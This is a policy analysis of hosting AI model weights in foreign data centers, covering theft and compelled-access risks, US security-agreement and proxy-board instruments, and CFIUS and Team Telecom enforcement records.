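# Trusted hosting of AI model weights in foreign countries: the record of security agreements, proxy boards and cleared custodians

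## What is being hosted abroad, and what could go wrong

A large trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, code or images, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Some owners now keep copies of their weights in foreign data centers, under foreign law. A hosting arrangement is the set of legal, organizational and technical controls under which they do so.

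Governments have decades of experience protecting sensitive assets held by parties they do not fully trust. They have signed security contracts with foreign investors, put boards of vetted citizens between foreign owners and their companies, and posted vetted custodians on site. These measures have produced a long record of contracts, penalties and audits. Governments and AI companies now have to judge whether that record is encouraging and how far it applies to AI weights hosted abroad, while the data centers are already being built.

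### Why the weights have to travel

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the processor has to read the weights from memory for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on memory hardware, calculates that for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the chip has to load all 140 gigabytes to produce a single token. Loading that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second network line would take almost two minutes. So a company cannot keep its weights in Virginia and do the computing in Abu Dhabi. It has to either send the user's question to Virginia or move the weights to Abu Dhabi.

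Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but the set they use changes from token to token, so the whole file still has to be kept close by. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they must be decrypted while the model is using them. Some chips now reduce this exposure by shielding data in memory from the machine's own operator, a technique called confidential computing, though how much it helps is still disputed.

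The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits), which is small for a data center. A 10-gigabit line carries 10¹⁰ bits per second, so it can copy the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is close to the example, with one trillion parameters. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machine, gives the file size as 1.1 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Heavy compression shrinks it to 223 gigabytes while keeping 91% of the accuracy, by Unsloth's measure. The compressed version would cross the same line in three minutes. Mistral lets anyone download this model, so nobody needs to steal it. Theft is a worry for models whose makers keep the weights private, and those makers rarely publish sizes. RAND (2024),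 an American research organization, put the largest models of its day in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Sending five terabytes over the same line would take just over an hour.

Someone who steals a model's weights seems to get most of the model's value. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids both that expense and the cost of the research behind the model. To run the stolen model, the thief also needs computing power, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, meaning how the weights are arranged. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and possible to infer from them. A company that runs its own model can monitor what customers do with it and cut them off, but it can't do this to a thief running a copy. Gekker and colleagues add that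 many of the safeguards are in the weights themselves, and that a modest amount of further training can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact.

Model weights are a different sort of asset from the chips beside them, although public debate often conflates the two. A thief has to physically remove chips, which is easier with some than with others. A standalone Nvidia H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. In either case, an inspector with a list of serial numbers can find out what is missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place and working, so the owner has to look for traces elsewhere, in access logs or in the volume of outgoing traffic. A data center can also cap that traffic, which is known as an egress limit.

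### Why build abroad at all

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings Institution, 2026) explains why companies host weights abroad despite these risks. Large AI data centers need gigawatts of electricity, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Permits are slow, and some counties have stopped new construction altogether. Other governments offer cheap energy, quick approval and subsidies, and the Gulf states also bring investment capital that AI developers want. The paper notes, however, that the United States is still one of the fastest countries in the world at getting power to new data centers, so the shortage at home is real but easy to exaggerate.

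Even so, the computing capacity planned abroad is large. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025), in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. A consortium under the Emirati company G42 is to build the campus with American partners.

Companies also host models abroad because a model close to its users answers faster, and because some customers insist on local processing. In February 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* announced that business customers could store their data in Europe, and by January 2026 eligible customers could also have the model itself run on chips in Europe or the United States. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* now lists the United Arab Emirates as well, but with only one, older model, GPT-5.2. The commitment covers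 only the work done on GPUs, the specialized chips that run the model. Sign-in, routing and some file handling may still happen elsewhere. But the GPU work requires the weights, so a customer who asks for its data to stay in the country is also asking, probably without thinking about it, for the model's weights to come there.

### The parties and the dangers

Suppose an American company's model runs in a data center in the Gulf. The company owns the weights. The operator, the firm that runs the data center, may be the same company, another American company, or a local one. The home state is the country whose asset needs protection, here the United States, and the host state is the country where the data center is located.

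The operator's nationality matters because international law recognizes a state's authority over what happens on its territory and also, though this is invoked less often, over its own nationals and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18% of them, or 48% when the projects are weighted by investment. These figures are rough, because the paper identifies no operator for more than half of the projects, but they suggest that a large share of the world's foreign computing capacity is subject to the authority of two governments. Which government prevails depends, according to the paper, on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

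Model weights hosted abroad face several dangers, and it helps to distinguish them because a control that stops one may do nothing about another.

Outside hacking is the most familiar danger. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, most of them with real precedents. Many work from anywhere in the world, so the danger from remote intruders is much the same whether the server is at home or abroad.

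An insider is someone with legitimate access whom an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or planted. The specialists RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, though they disagreed about much else. Hosting abroad arguably increases this risk because much of the staff will be local. The home state will find them harder to vet, and the host state can put pressure on their families.

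Compelled access is access that the host state obtains by legal order or by force. This risk comes entirely from hosting the weights on foreign soil. Brookings notes that even close allies can legally make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that these powers do not always suit American interests. The operator's staff may have done nothing wrong and may have no lawful way to refuse.

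Seizure means that the host state, or whoever has displaced it, takes the machines. If the servers lose power and the decryption keys were held in another country, the new possessor may have little more than encrypted disks. But whoever seizes servers that keep running may have a working model and time to study it.

A physical attack destroys or disables the site, as Iranian drones did to Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. This interrupts service and ruins expensive equipment, but the owner presumably has other copies of the weights, and the attacker does not obtain a copy.

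Brookings also worries that a country hosting enough of another's AI industry can use this as leverage to make demands, without touching the servers. This is a real drawback of building abroad, but security controls at the data center can do little about it.

RAND's list mostly assumes a foreign government working by stealth. RAND warns that organizations in countries whose intelligence services habitually use state power on their own soil will find their weights significantly harder to secure than its analysis implies. RAND was referring to the country where an AI company is based, but the reasoning applies equally to a country that hosts the company's weights.

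### The owner and the soil

The whole inquiry turns on a mismatch between the problem governments have practice with and the one they now face.

In the United States the main instrument is the mitigation agreement, a contract that lets a deal go ahead on security conditions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews the deals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), its jurisdiction centers on transactions that could give foreigners control of an American business, along with certain smaller investments and real estate purchases. Companies that do classified work can use a stronger device, the proxy board. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the foreign owner gives up most ownership rights to American citizens whom the government has approved and cleared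 for secret information, and these citizens vote the owner's shares.

In all these arrangements, the owner is foreign and the asset is in America. The US government distrusts the owner, but the laboratory, files and employees are within its jurisdiction, so it can send inspectors, demand records, prosecute a manager or force a sale.

Weights hosted abroad reverse this arrangement. The owner is domestic and more or less trusted, but the building is in another country's territory. American inspectors need the host state's permission to enter. An American court can order an American operator to act and punish it for disobeying, but it cannot send marshals to the server room. The host state can also refuse a visa to a vetted on-site custodian, or arrest him.

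Some of the available evidence applies more directly than the rest to hosting model weights abroad. Laboratory attacks on chips apply directly because they work in any country, and so do calculations of how fast a file can leave a building. AI already hosted abroad is exactly the case in question, but the experience goes back only to about 2024. Weapons and equipment guarded on foreign soil are in a similar legal position, with a domestic owner and a foreign location, but they are a different kind of asset. A stolen weapon is visibly missing, while copying weights leaves the original in place. Data and cloud services run by trusted intermediaries are a closer match for the asset, because data can be copied as silently as weights, but a weaker match for the legal position, because in some cases the data stays in the home state.

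Enforcement records of mitigation agreements and audits of proxy boards apply to weights hosted abroad only by analogy, and the failures they record are better evidence than the successes. If monitors at home missed violations for years despite having subpoenas and police behind them, there is little reason to expect monitors abroad to do better. Monitors who did well at home may have relied on legal powers that don't extend abroad. However, a foreign investor under a mitigation agreement may have a motive to break it, whereas the owner of hosted weights has commercial reasons to keep them safe. Failures caused by an owner's unwillingness to comply should therefore count for less than failures of access, staffing or attention.

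### Protection, breach and detection

An arrangement protects weights if, while it runs, nobody obtains a copy of them or control over them except the people it authorizes. A fire that destroys the data center is not a failure of protection in this sense, but an unauthorized copy held by a government ministry is, even if the data center runs perfectly for years.

A breach is any access, copying or transfer of control that the terms forbid. Some breaches are harmless, as when an engineer without the right clearance logs in and out without looking at anything. They still matter because they show that a safeguard failed, and because they make up most of the records of older agreements. Exfiltration, which means copying weights out of where they are supposed to stay, is the breach that nobody can reverse.

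A breach counts as detected when the party that the arrangement protects finds out about it. The operator may know long before and say nothing. The detection lag is the time between the breach and its detection. Given the 13 minutes in the worked example, an alarm the next morning would be too late to protect the weights, though very fast by the standards of the security field. It could still allow the route to be closed and the next model to be kept out of the building. But RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known breaches is therefore good evidence of security only where someone was looking in a way that would have found one.

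## Legal texts: what security agreements and proxy boards require

American security agreements put people who answer to the government inside a company to monitor it, and keep the foreign owner away from certain files, rooms and decisions. The exact wording matters because many of the clauses were written on the assumption that the company is in the United States.

### Inside a CFIUS agreement

CFIUS may impose security terms on a deal only if no other law deals adequately with the risk. According to CFIUS, the law also requires the terms to be "reasonably calculated" to be effective and to let officials verify, monitor and enforce compliance. A foreign investor's promise not to read a company's source code would presumably fail this test unless someone could check whether the investor had read it. *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security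 Agreements* says officials also consider whether they can trust the parties and whether the agreement takes account of the parties' motives and incentives.

CFIUS has confidentiality obligations and seldom publishes an agreement, but it does describe some of the promises that companies have broken, which gives a fair idea of the clauses. Suppose a foreign company buys an American firm with one sensitive product line. The agreement may require the firm to move that line into a protected subsidiary, a separate company whose sensitive assets the buyer may not access. If splitting the firm is impractical, the agreement may instead confine the protected information to a segregated network. Limits on access cover both physical access to the rooms and machines and logical access through an account or a network connection.

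The agreement assigns people to enforce these limits. A security officer oversees daily compliance. A security director may sit on the board, often with a security committee of other directors. CFIUS expects all of them to act in what they reasonably believe to be the national security interest of the United States, and to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company. They may not advise the company on matters that conflict with these duties. CFIUS can also bring in outside monitors and auditors, who often have technical skills that its own staff lack.

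Agreements also commonly require incident reports, record keeping and periodic certificates of compliance, according to CFIUS's list of typical terms. The reporting duty matters a lot because officials rarely visit. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, counted 40 on-site inspections in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. CFIUS was monitoring more than 200 agreements in late 2024, so if that number hasn't changed much, the average company can expect a visit about once every five years.

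If a company breaches its agreement, the US government can fine it, negotiate a repair plan, seek a court injunction or, in some circumstances, reopen its review of the whole deal. The maximum fine used to be $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024) raised it for agreements made on or after December 26, 2024. The maximum for each violation of those agreements is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's stake in the American business, measured either at the time of the deal or at the time of the violation.

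The change matters most for very small deals and for companies that have grown. For a $100,000 purchase, the maximum penalty rises from $250,000 to $5 million. If an investor paid $40 million for a start-up that is worth $900 million when the investor breaks the agreement, the maximum rises from $40 million to $900 million. The old limit still applies to older agreements, including all of the 200-odd that CFIUS was monitoring when it issued the rule. For agreements signed before October 11, 2018, the government also has to show intent or gross negligence.

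### The ladder for companies with secrets

Companies that do classified work come under a separate system for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company then has no access to classified information until it adopts measures that satisfy the government, although a company that already has access may keep it during negotiations if nothing appears to be at risk. A CFIUS agreement does not count as such a measure.

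There are five standard instruments for mitigating foreign ownership. The table is based on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and the contractor rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| Instrument | Who votes the foreign shares | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner still decides | Limits on the company's access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner | Nobody representing the owner | Ordinary rights of a small shareholder | None listed |
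| Security control agreement | The owner | The owner's representative and at least one cleared American outside director | Ordinary rights of a minority shareholder | None |
| Special security agreement | The owner | One or two representatives of the owner, three cleared outside directors, one or two cleared officers | Most business matters, under the eye of the outside directors | The most sensitive categories may need special permission |
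| Proxy agreement | At least three cleared Americans | The proxy holders and any directors they appoint | Consent to asset sales, mortgages, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy filings | None |
| Voting trust | Cleared American trustees, who also hold legal title | The trustees and any directors they elect | The same as under a proxy agreement | None |

DCSA illustrates the board resolution with a British citizen who owns 10% of the shares, too few to elect a director. The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep him away from classified information, and repeats the certification every year. A Danish company with 25% of the shares and a right to a board seat would call for a security control agreement.

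A special security agreement is for a foreign owner that controls the company and wants a say in running it. The owner's representatives stay in the minority on the board. Because the owner has this say, the company may lose access to "proscribed information", which means Top Secret material, certain intelligence, special access programs, codes and nuclear weapons data. To regain access, the company may need a finding that its access is consistent with the national interest. The agency responsible for the information may also have to agree, so the Department of Energy can refuse to share nuclear data even if the Pentagon is willing.

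Under a proxy agreement the owner gives up much more, and the company can compete for any classified contract. The only difference under a voting trust is that the trustees hold legal title to the owner's interest as well as its votes. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, considers the proxy agreement more intrusive, but DCSA describes the two as substantially identical.

DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* sets rules to keep the proxy holders independent. The owner nominates the first proxy holders, but they must be American citizens living in the United States, with no earlier ties to the owner or the company, and DCSA must approve them. The owner can remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct or, with DCSA's permission, for breaking the agreement. The remaining proxy holders nominate any successor. The owner may veto two nominees without giving a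 reason, but it needs reasonable cause to appeal against a third whom DCSA has approved.

Proxy holders may not take direction from the owner. They must put the American national interest first, then the interests of the company and its shareholders where these are compatible with it. They keep copies of all their official communications for DCSA to inspect. The job can be part-time, since the template requires only four meetings a year and each proxy holder has to attend just half of those that formally require their presence. The company pays them on terms they negotiate with the owner and cannot change while they serve.

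Outside directors under a special security agreement must separate the owner only from the company's classified work, while proxy holders must separate the owner from the whole company. In its guidelines, the Defense Security Service (2009), DCSA's predecessor, told nominees for all these posts that they were expected to represent the national security interests of the United States.

Under every instrument stricter than a board resolution, the cleared directors form a government security committee. The company's security officer is the committee's main adviser, and management can't appoint or replace the officer without the committee chairman's consent. The officer works with detailed plans that DCSA has approved. A technology control plan covers badges, escorts and separate work areas for employees and visitors who are not American citizens. An electronic communications plan shows which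 networks the company shares with its parent and how it protects the rest, including firewalls and remote administration. The company generally may not share an address with its parent.

Each year the committee's chairman reports every failure to comply, accidental or deliberate, to DCSA, and DCSA meets the committee to review how the arrangement is working. If the company cannot protect classified information, the government can revoke its access without first winning a lawsuit. For a firm that depends on classified contracts, losing access could be a worse penalty than a large fine.

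### Unclassified assets

The weights of a commercial AI model are not normally classified, so they fall outside this system. DCSA currently deals with foreign ownership only when a contractor needs classified information for a classified contract (McGuireWoods, *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026).

On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed to change this. Contractors with unclassified awards of more than $5 million would have to disclose their owners and any foreign influence, and put any required safeguards in place, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). Commercial products and services would be exempt unless the Pentagon specifically decided otherwise. The rule would also cover subcontractors at any tier, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Comments closed on July 6. ISI Defense's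 *How FOCI Boards Work*, a later guide for contractors, still described the rule as a proposal, with a final version expected later in 2026. The guide also cites the Pentagon's estimate that DCSA's annual caseload would grow from about 2,000 to about 41,000. Unless DCSA's staff also grew, each company would get much less of its attention.

The rule would do little to protect weights hosted abroad. It would apply to a foreign operator only if the operator worked on a Pentagon contract, and renting out computing power is usually a commercial service. But the proposal separates instruments such as security agreements and proxy boards from classified secrets, which makes it easier to imagine using one to protect a model.

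### A proxy agreement for a data center in the Gulf

Suppose a holding company in a Gulf state owns an operator there, and an American developer wants to run its model in the operator's data center. The developer takes DCSA's proxy agreement, which along with the voting trust is the strongest standard instrument, and replaces each reference to classified information with "weights."

The owner first has to agree to sign. In the United States, owners sign because they want a security clearance for the company. This operator doesn't need one, and CFIUS can't require the agreement because the operator is not an American business. The developer could make the agreement a condition of doing business with the operator, or the US government could make it a condition of exporting the chips. What follows assumes that one of these works and the owner signs.

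The clauses about the proxy holders still work well for a site in the Gulf. The proxy holders are Americans living in the United States, so American courts can reach them and the US government can withdraw their clearances. The template also requires them to meet in the United States, which protects them from arrest in the Gulf but keeps them out of the building they are supposed to control.

Their authority over the operator is weaker. The template allows that it may override the company law of an American state such as Delaware, but it cannot override that of a Gulf state. A judge there might rule that directors who put American interests first are violating their duties, or might let the owner take its votes back. A voting trust would also give the trustees legal title to the shares, but the same judge could set that aside.

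The owner also promises not to seek access to the weights or to influence how the operator handles them. This promise still has some force if the owner has property in the United States or hopes to do more business there. But it binds only the owner and its affiliates, which the template defines by corporate control, so a ministry or intelligence service that holds no shares in the operator is not bound. Even if the state owns the holding company and has signed as its ultimate parent, the proxy agreement can neutralize only its power as an owner. The state can still make and enforce laws, including by sending police to the data center.

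That does almost nothing to address compelled access. An order from the host state would go to the engineers and managers on site. The contract would require them to report the order to the security officer, but the order might forbid them to mention it. The officer could be an American with the right to refuse local managers, but would need a visa from the host state to be there.

The technology control plan would also be hard to apply in a Gulf data center because it restricts people who are not American citizens. They are a minority of employees and visitors in an American factory, but may be most of the workforce in the Gulf, including the guards and electricians. The developer could fly in Americans for every job near the servers or, more realistically, reserve one locked hall for American staff. This would help against a curious or corrupt employee, but would not stop soldiers.

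Of all the parts of the contract, the electronic communications plan probably loses the least effectiveness abroad. The developer can keep the operator's office network apart from the servers that hold the weights, administer those servers from the United States, and send copies of the access logs there as they are written. An American reviewer can then spot unusual activity without the host state's permission. The plan depends on equipment that someone in the building could tamper with, but it at least creates a record outside the host state's reach. It is also the only part of the contract that works at close to the speed needed, since a copy takes 13 minutes and the board meets four times a year.

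Two clauses would need redrafting. Under the template, the proxy holders need the owner's consent to sell or dispose of a substantial part of the company's assets. An owner could argue that this covers erasing the model, so the contract should state that the weights belong to the developer, who may delete them at any time without anyone's consent. The ban on sharing an address with the parent company offers much less protection when the government the developer fears controls the whole city.

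As a sanction, revoking a clearance has no effect on an operator that never had one. But the developer can stop sending new models, and the US government can refuse further chips or pursue the owner's American property. These threats could be powerful against a country that has invested billions in AI, but they work by deterrence, and only if someone discovers the breach.

The inspection clause most clearly needs the host government's signature, because a private contract binds only the operator. The two governments would need an agreement like those the United States has with several countries that launch rockets carrying American technology. It could guarantee visas for inspectors and custodians, and include a promise by the host government not to demand the weights. If the host government broke that promise, the developer could not sue it the way it could sue an operator, and the remedy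 would be diplomatic.

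## Enforcement records: how often mitigation agreements were broken, and who noticed

CFIUS has published nine penalties, all since 2018. Eight were against companies that broke security terms, and the ninth was against a foreign buyer whose filing contained forged documents and signatures. Even in 2023 and 2024, its busiest years, CFIUS published only three penalties a year for broken terms, or about one for every 80 agreements it was monitoring.

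This rate counts only violations that were punished. The full rate must be higher, but nobody seems to know by how much. The best outside review of the system is *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. Officials at the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, told the auditors that they had trouble counting violations because the agencies monitoring the agreements keep records in different ways, and a single incident reported by a company may turn out to be several violations or none. The officials said that most violations so far had been minor or technical, such as a missed reporting deadline.

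### What failed

The table sorts the eight penalties for broken security terms by what went wrong, using CFIUS's own descriptions.

| What failed | Year | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of access to data | 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile did not prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late |
| Control of access to data | 2019 | $750,000 | A company under a temporary order did not properly restrict and monitor access to protected data |
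| Separation of assets | 2024 | $18 million | The parties to a deal did not properly move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| Oversight inside the company | 2024 | $8.5 million | Majority shareholders removed every independent director |
| Oversight inside the company | 2018 | $1 million | A company repeatedly broke its agreement, including by not setting up security policies and not reporting adequately |
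| Sale of the foreign stake | 2023 | $200,000 | The foreign owner missed the deadline for selling |
| Sale of the foreign stake | 2023 | $100,000 | Another foreign owner missed its deadline |
| Notice to customers | 2023 | $990,000 | An American company twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website |

The list may be incomplete. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024 reports four penalties that year for breaches of mitigation agreements, one more than CFIUS has publicly described. Either one case remains confidential or CFIUS counted the cases differently in the two places.

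The largest penalty went to T-Mobile US, a phone company controlled by the German firm Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile signed a National Security Agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. The company also reported some incidents late, which delayed the investigation. CFIUS issued a first penalty notice in 2023 and settled the case for $60 million in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. This is the only published case in which CFIUS concluded that a violation had harmed national security.

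T-Mobile's account is much milder. In a statement reported by Insurance Journal, the company blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said these affected "information shared from a small number of law enforcement information requests," but that the data never left the law enforcement community. T-Mobile also said it reported the problem promptly and dealt with it quickly. The two accounts conflict on the timing of at least some of the incidents, and CFIUS has not published enough for outsiders to tell which is right or what harm was done.

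Neither account mentions the German owner obtaining anything. The failure looks like an accident during a difficult merger of computer systems. This fits what Treasury officials told GAO, that violations typically happen soon after an agreement takes effect, while the company is still working the new rules into its business. An AI developer that installs a new model in a foreign data center every few months might go through this period repeatedly.

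The merger was worth $23 billion, which was also the maximum fine for a single violation under the old rules. T-Mobile paid about a quarter of one percent of that, so the maximum did not limit the fine.

In the $8.5 million case, a company's majority shareholders organized the removal of all its independent directors. This left the security director position vacant and the board's government security committee defunct, so nobody did the oversight the agreement assigned to them. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had broken the agreement by transferring intellectual property to third parties. CFIUS does not say whether the two matters were connected.

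The directors who were supposed to protect the company's secrets from its shareholders depended on those shareholders for their seats. The Pentagon's proxy agreement addresses this weakness by limiting shareholders' power to remove directors, but a court in the Gulf might not enforce that limit.

In the $18 million case, a foreign company was buying some of an American business's assets. The agreement required the parties to put certain sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, but they failed to ensure this. The buyer could therefore have gained access to the assets that the agreement covered, although CFIUS does not claim that it did. The parties agreed to pay the fine and that the buyer would sell its interest in the subsidiary that holds the assets. CFIUS may waive parts of the fine once they have completed the sale and other corrective steps.

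Something similar could happen to hosted weights if a developer believed its model was running in the locked hall while a copy sat on ordinary servers next door. A forced sale would be a less effective remedy there, because it ends a buyer's future access to a factory or laboratory but does not remove a file the buyer has already copied.

### Violations that drew only a letter

CFIUS sometimes sends a company a formal letter recording a violation instead of fining it. The violation may then count against the company if it commits another. CFIUS generally reserves these letters for first-time, accidental and limited violations that did not harm national security and had little potential to do so.

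Three of its examples sound more serious than that. One company failed to keep protected information on a segregated network. Another violated a CFIUS order by transferring assets to a company that certain foreign persons controlled. A third did not prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. The fourth is a late filing.

There may be good reasons for the leniency. For example, the person who opened the restricted files may have been an engineer in the next office who closed them again and reported it. But poor control of access to protected data cost another company $750,000 in 2019, so the outcome depends on the circumstances rather than the type of failure, and CFIUS keeps most of those circumstances confidential.

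CFIUS can treat a brief lapse in access control as minor if it has reason to think nobody took anything. That practice would need to change for model weights, because someone could take everything of value during a brief lapse. Investigators would have to establish that no copy had left before calling the lapse minor.

CFIUS does not publish the number of letters it sends about potential violations. GAO obtained figures for the letters agencies had sent, but left them out of the public version of its audit because the Treasury considered them sensitive. Those figures would estimate the violation rate better than the number of penalties does.

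### How often officials look

CFIUS was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions at the end of 2024 and 234 at the end of 2025. It made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025. At those rates, the average time between visits to a company would be about three years (242 ÷ 79) and nearly six years (234 ÷ 40), respectively.

The slower rate is the normal one. MLex gives a five-year average of 47 visits a year, or 39 if 2024 is excluded. It links the 2024 peak to the Biden administration's emphasis on compliance, and the decline to the Trump administration, which has criticized open-ended agreements and prefers measures that a company can complete by a set date. Furloughs and staff shortages may also have reduced the number of visits. The government went without funding for part of 2025, and CFIUS reports considerable staff shortages as a result.

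Agreements also vary widely around the average. Treasury officials told GAO that complex or troubled cases may need several visits a year, while simple ones may need none. Almost half of the agreements the Pentagon was monitoring at the end of 2022 involved supplying a product to the government, and to check one of these, an official may only need to confirm that the company still makes the product. If half of all agreements were like this and received no visits, the other half would have had a visit about every three years at the 2025 rate. Agreements about data security need more work, and one covering the weights of a leading AI model would presumably be among the highest priorities for monitoring.

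During a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and systems, and check who can get into the rooms and computer accounts. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Department of Energy physicists. They arrange the visit with the company beforehand and draw up an agenda. This is a sensible way to find out-of-date policies and poor training, but it is less likely to catch someone concealing a violation, because they have several weeks to prepare.

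GAO concluded that monitoring had not kept up with the workload. The number of active agreements rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, roughly quadrupling in the second half of that period. The Treasury believed it should generally visit companies at least once a year but visited many of them about once every three years. The Pentagon wanted to make one or two visits a year in each case but did not have the staff. It aimed to give each case officer no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. The Department of Energy sometimes declined to lead agreements in its own area of expertise because it lacked the resources, and left them to an agency with more.

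Officials were also slow to act on what they found. Every member of CFIUS has to agree before the committee can impose a penalty, and the committee had no written procedure for reaching agreement. Officials told GAO that this had delayed the response to some violations and used up staff time. GAO made five recommendations, including written procedures for enforcement and for retiring outdated agreements, and regular discussions among the agencies about staffing. The Treasury accepted all five. Its CFIUS program had already grown from the equivalent of 88 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023 to 122 the next year, according to MLex. The larger staff may help explain the 79 visits in 2024, but it didn't prevent the decline the year after.

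GAO audited the government's monitoring and did not test whether the companies were complying. It interviewed officials, examined their procedures and read a sample of 19 agreements. Of these, 17 required the company to appoint people with particular qualifications, such as a security officer, 16 gave the government a right to inspect, and only eight required an outside auditor or monitor. The sample was too small and selective to represent all the agreements, but it suggests that many companies go for years with only their own staff checking on them.

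### Who noticed

CFIUS rarely reveals how it learned of a violation. Colin Costello, a lawyer at Freshfields who was the intelligence agencies' main representative to CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. He added that the government often forgives first offenders.

These two facts are probably connected. When CFIUS chooses between a fine and a letter, it considers whether the company promptly reported the problem and fixed it, so a company that finds a small mistake has a good reason to report it. The policy is sensible because the government learns of many problems that its own officials would never have found. But it also skews the record towards honest mistakes, since companies won't report breaches they commit on purpose and can't report those they haven't noticed.

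A few of the published cases contain clues about who noticed the violations. The company that left the ownership statement off its website had not reported itself, so someone else must have spotted the omission. Although anyone could have seen it on the website, the violations lasted long enough for CFIUS to cite their duration as an aggravating factor. In the T-Mobile case, CFIUS complained that the company's late reports had delayed its investigation, which implies that it relied on the company to learn what had happened. The shareholders who removed the directors could hardly have kept it secret for long, since the government has to approve a security director and would presumably notice the vacancy. CFIUS also accepts tips from the public, but it does not say whether any of these cases began with one.

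Relying on self-reporting would be a particular problem in a foreign data center, where the host state could order the operator's engineers to keep quiet. Even if the developer learned of a breach from its own access logs, it might not promptly tell the US government, because the news could alarm investors and lead officials to restrict its business abroad. A legal duty to report would help, but T-Mobile had one and, according to CFIUS, still reported late.

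### Team Telecom and the Chinese carriers

The worst known lapse in monitoring happened outside CFIUS. A foreign-owned phone company needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls to and from the United States. For years the FCC took security advice from Team Telecom, an informal group of officials from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. Team Telecom could ask a carrier to sign a security agreement and was then responsible for checking that the carrier complied.

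In 2020 a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee published an investigation of three carriers owned by the Chinese government. Team Telecom had signed security agreements with two of them, in 2007 and 2009, and had made two site visits to each by the time of the investigation. The subcommittee found that the FCC and Team Telecom had failed to monitor the carriers.

Four visits in a combined 24 years comes to one every six years. Senators treated that rate as a scandal in this program, but it is almost exactly the average for CFIUS agreements in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to CFIUS, because most of its agreements probably place a security officer inside the company and many of the foreign owners come from friendly countries. Chinese state carriers, on the other hand, should have been among the first companies to be visited.

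The FCC revoked China Telecom's authorization in 2021, 14 years after the first of the two agreements. Senator Tom Carper, who led the investigation with Senator Rob Portman, said the decision followed directly from their work. If so, the FCC acted because of pressure from Congress, and monitoring the agreements had not been enough to prompt action.

*Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile were still deeply embedded in American networks after losing their authorizations or failing to get them. The FCC can limit what these companies sell, but it cannot take away their equipment or end their connections with other networks. The committee also found that their American subsidiaries were not truly independent of the parent companies in China and Hong Kong. None of the three cooperated until the committee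 issued subpoenas.

The committee also reports unusual internet routing that coincided with well-known hacks by the Chinese state. The timing is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the carriers took part. The committee raises the routing as a concern about what the carriers' remaining operations might make possible.

Unlike a data center operator in the Gulf, these carriers are owned by a government that the United States regards as an adversary, so their lack of independence is weak evidence about how a friendlier operator would behave. Team Telecom's failure is stronger evidence, because its officials had every reason to be suspicious and could visit the carriers' offices without a visa, but rarely did. The aftermath is also a warning, because a government that struggles to remove a company's equipment from its own networks would find it even harder to recover servers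 from another country.

### The case that the agreements work

A defender of mitigation agreements can point to the small number of known harms. CFIUS has monitored more than 200 agreements for several years and has published one case of actual harm to national security. In the other cases, it describes an increased risk, a possible risk or only a failure to follow the terms. If foreign owners were regularly stealing from American companies without security officers noticing, more cases would probably have become public.

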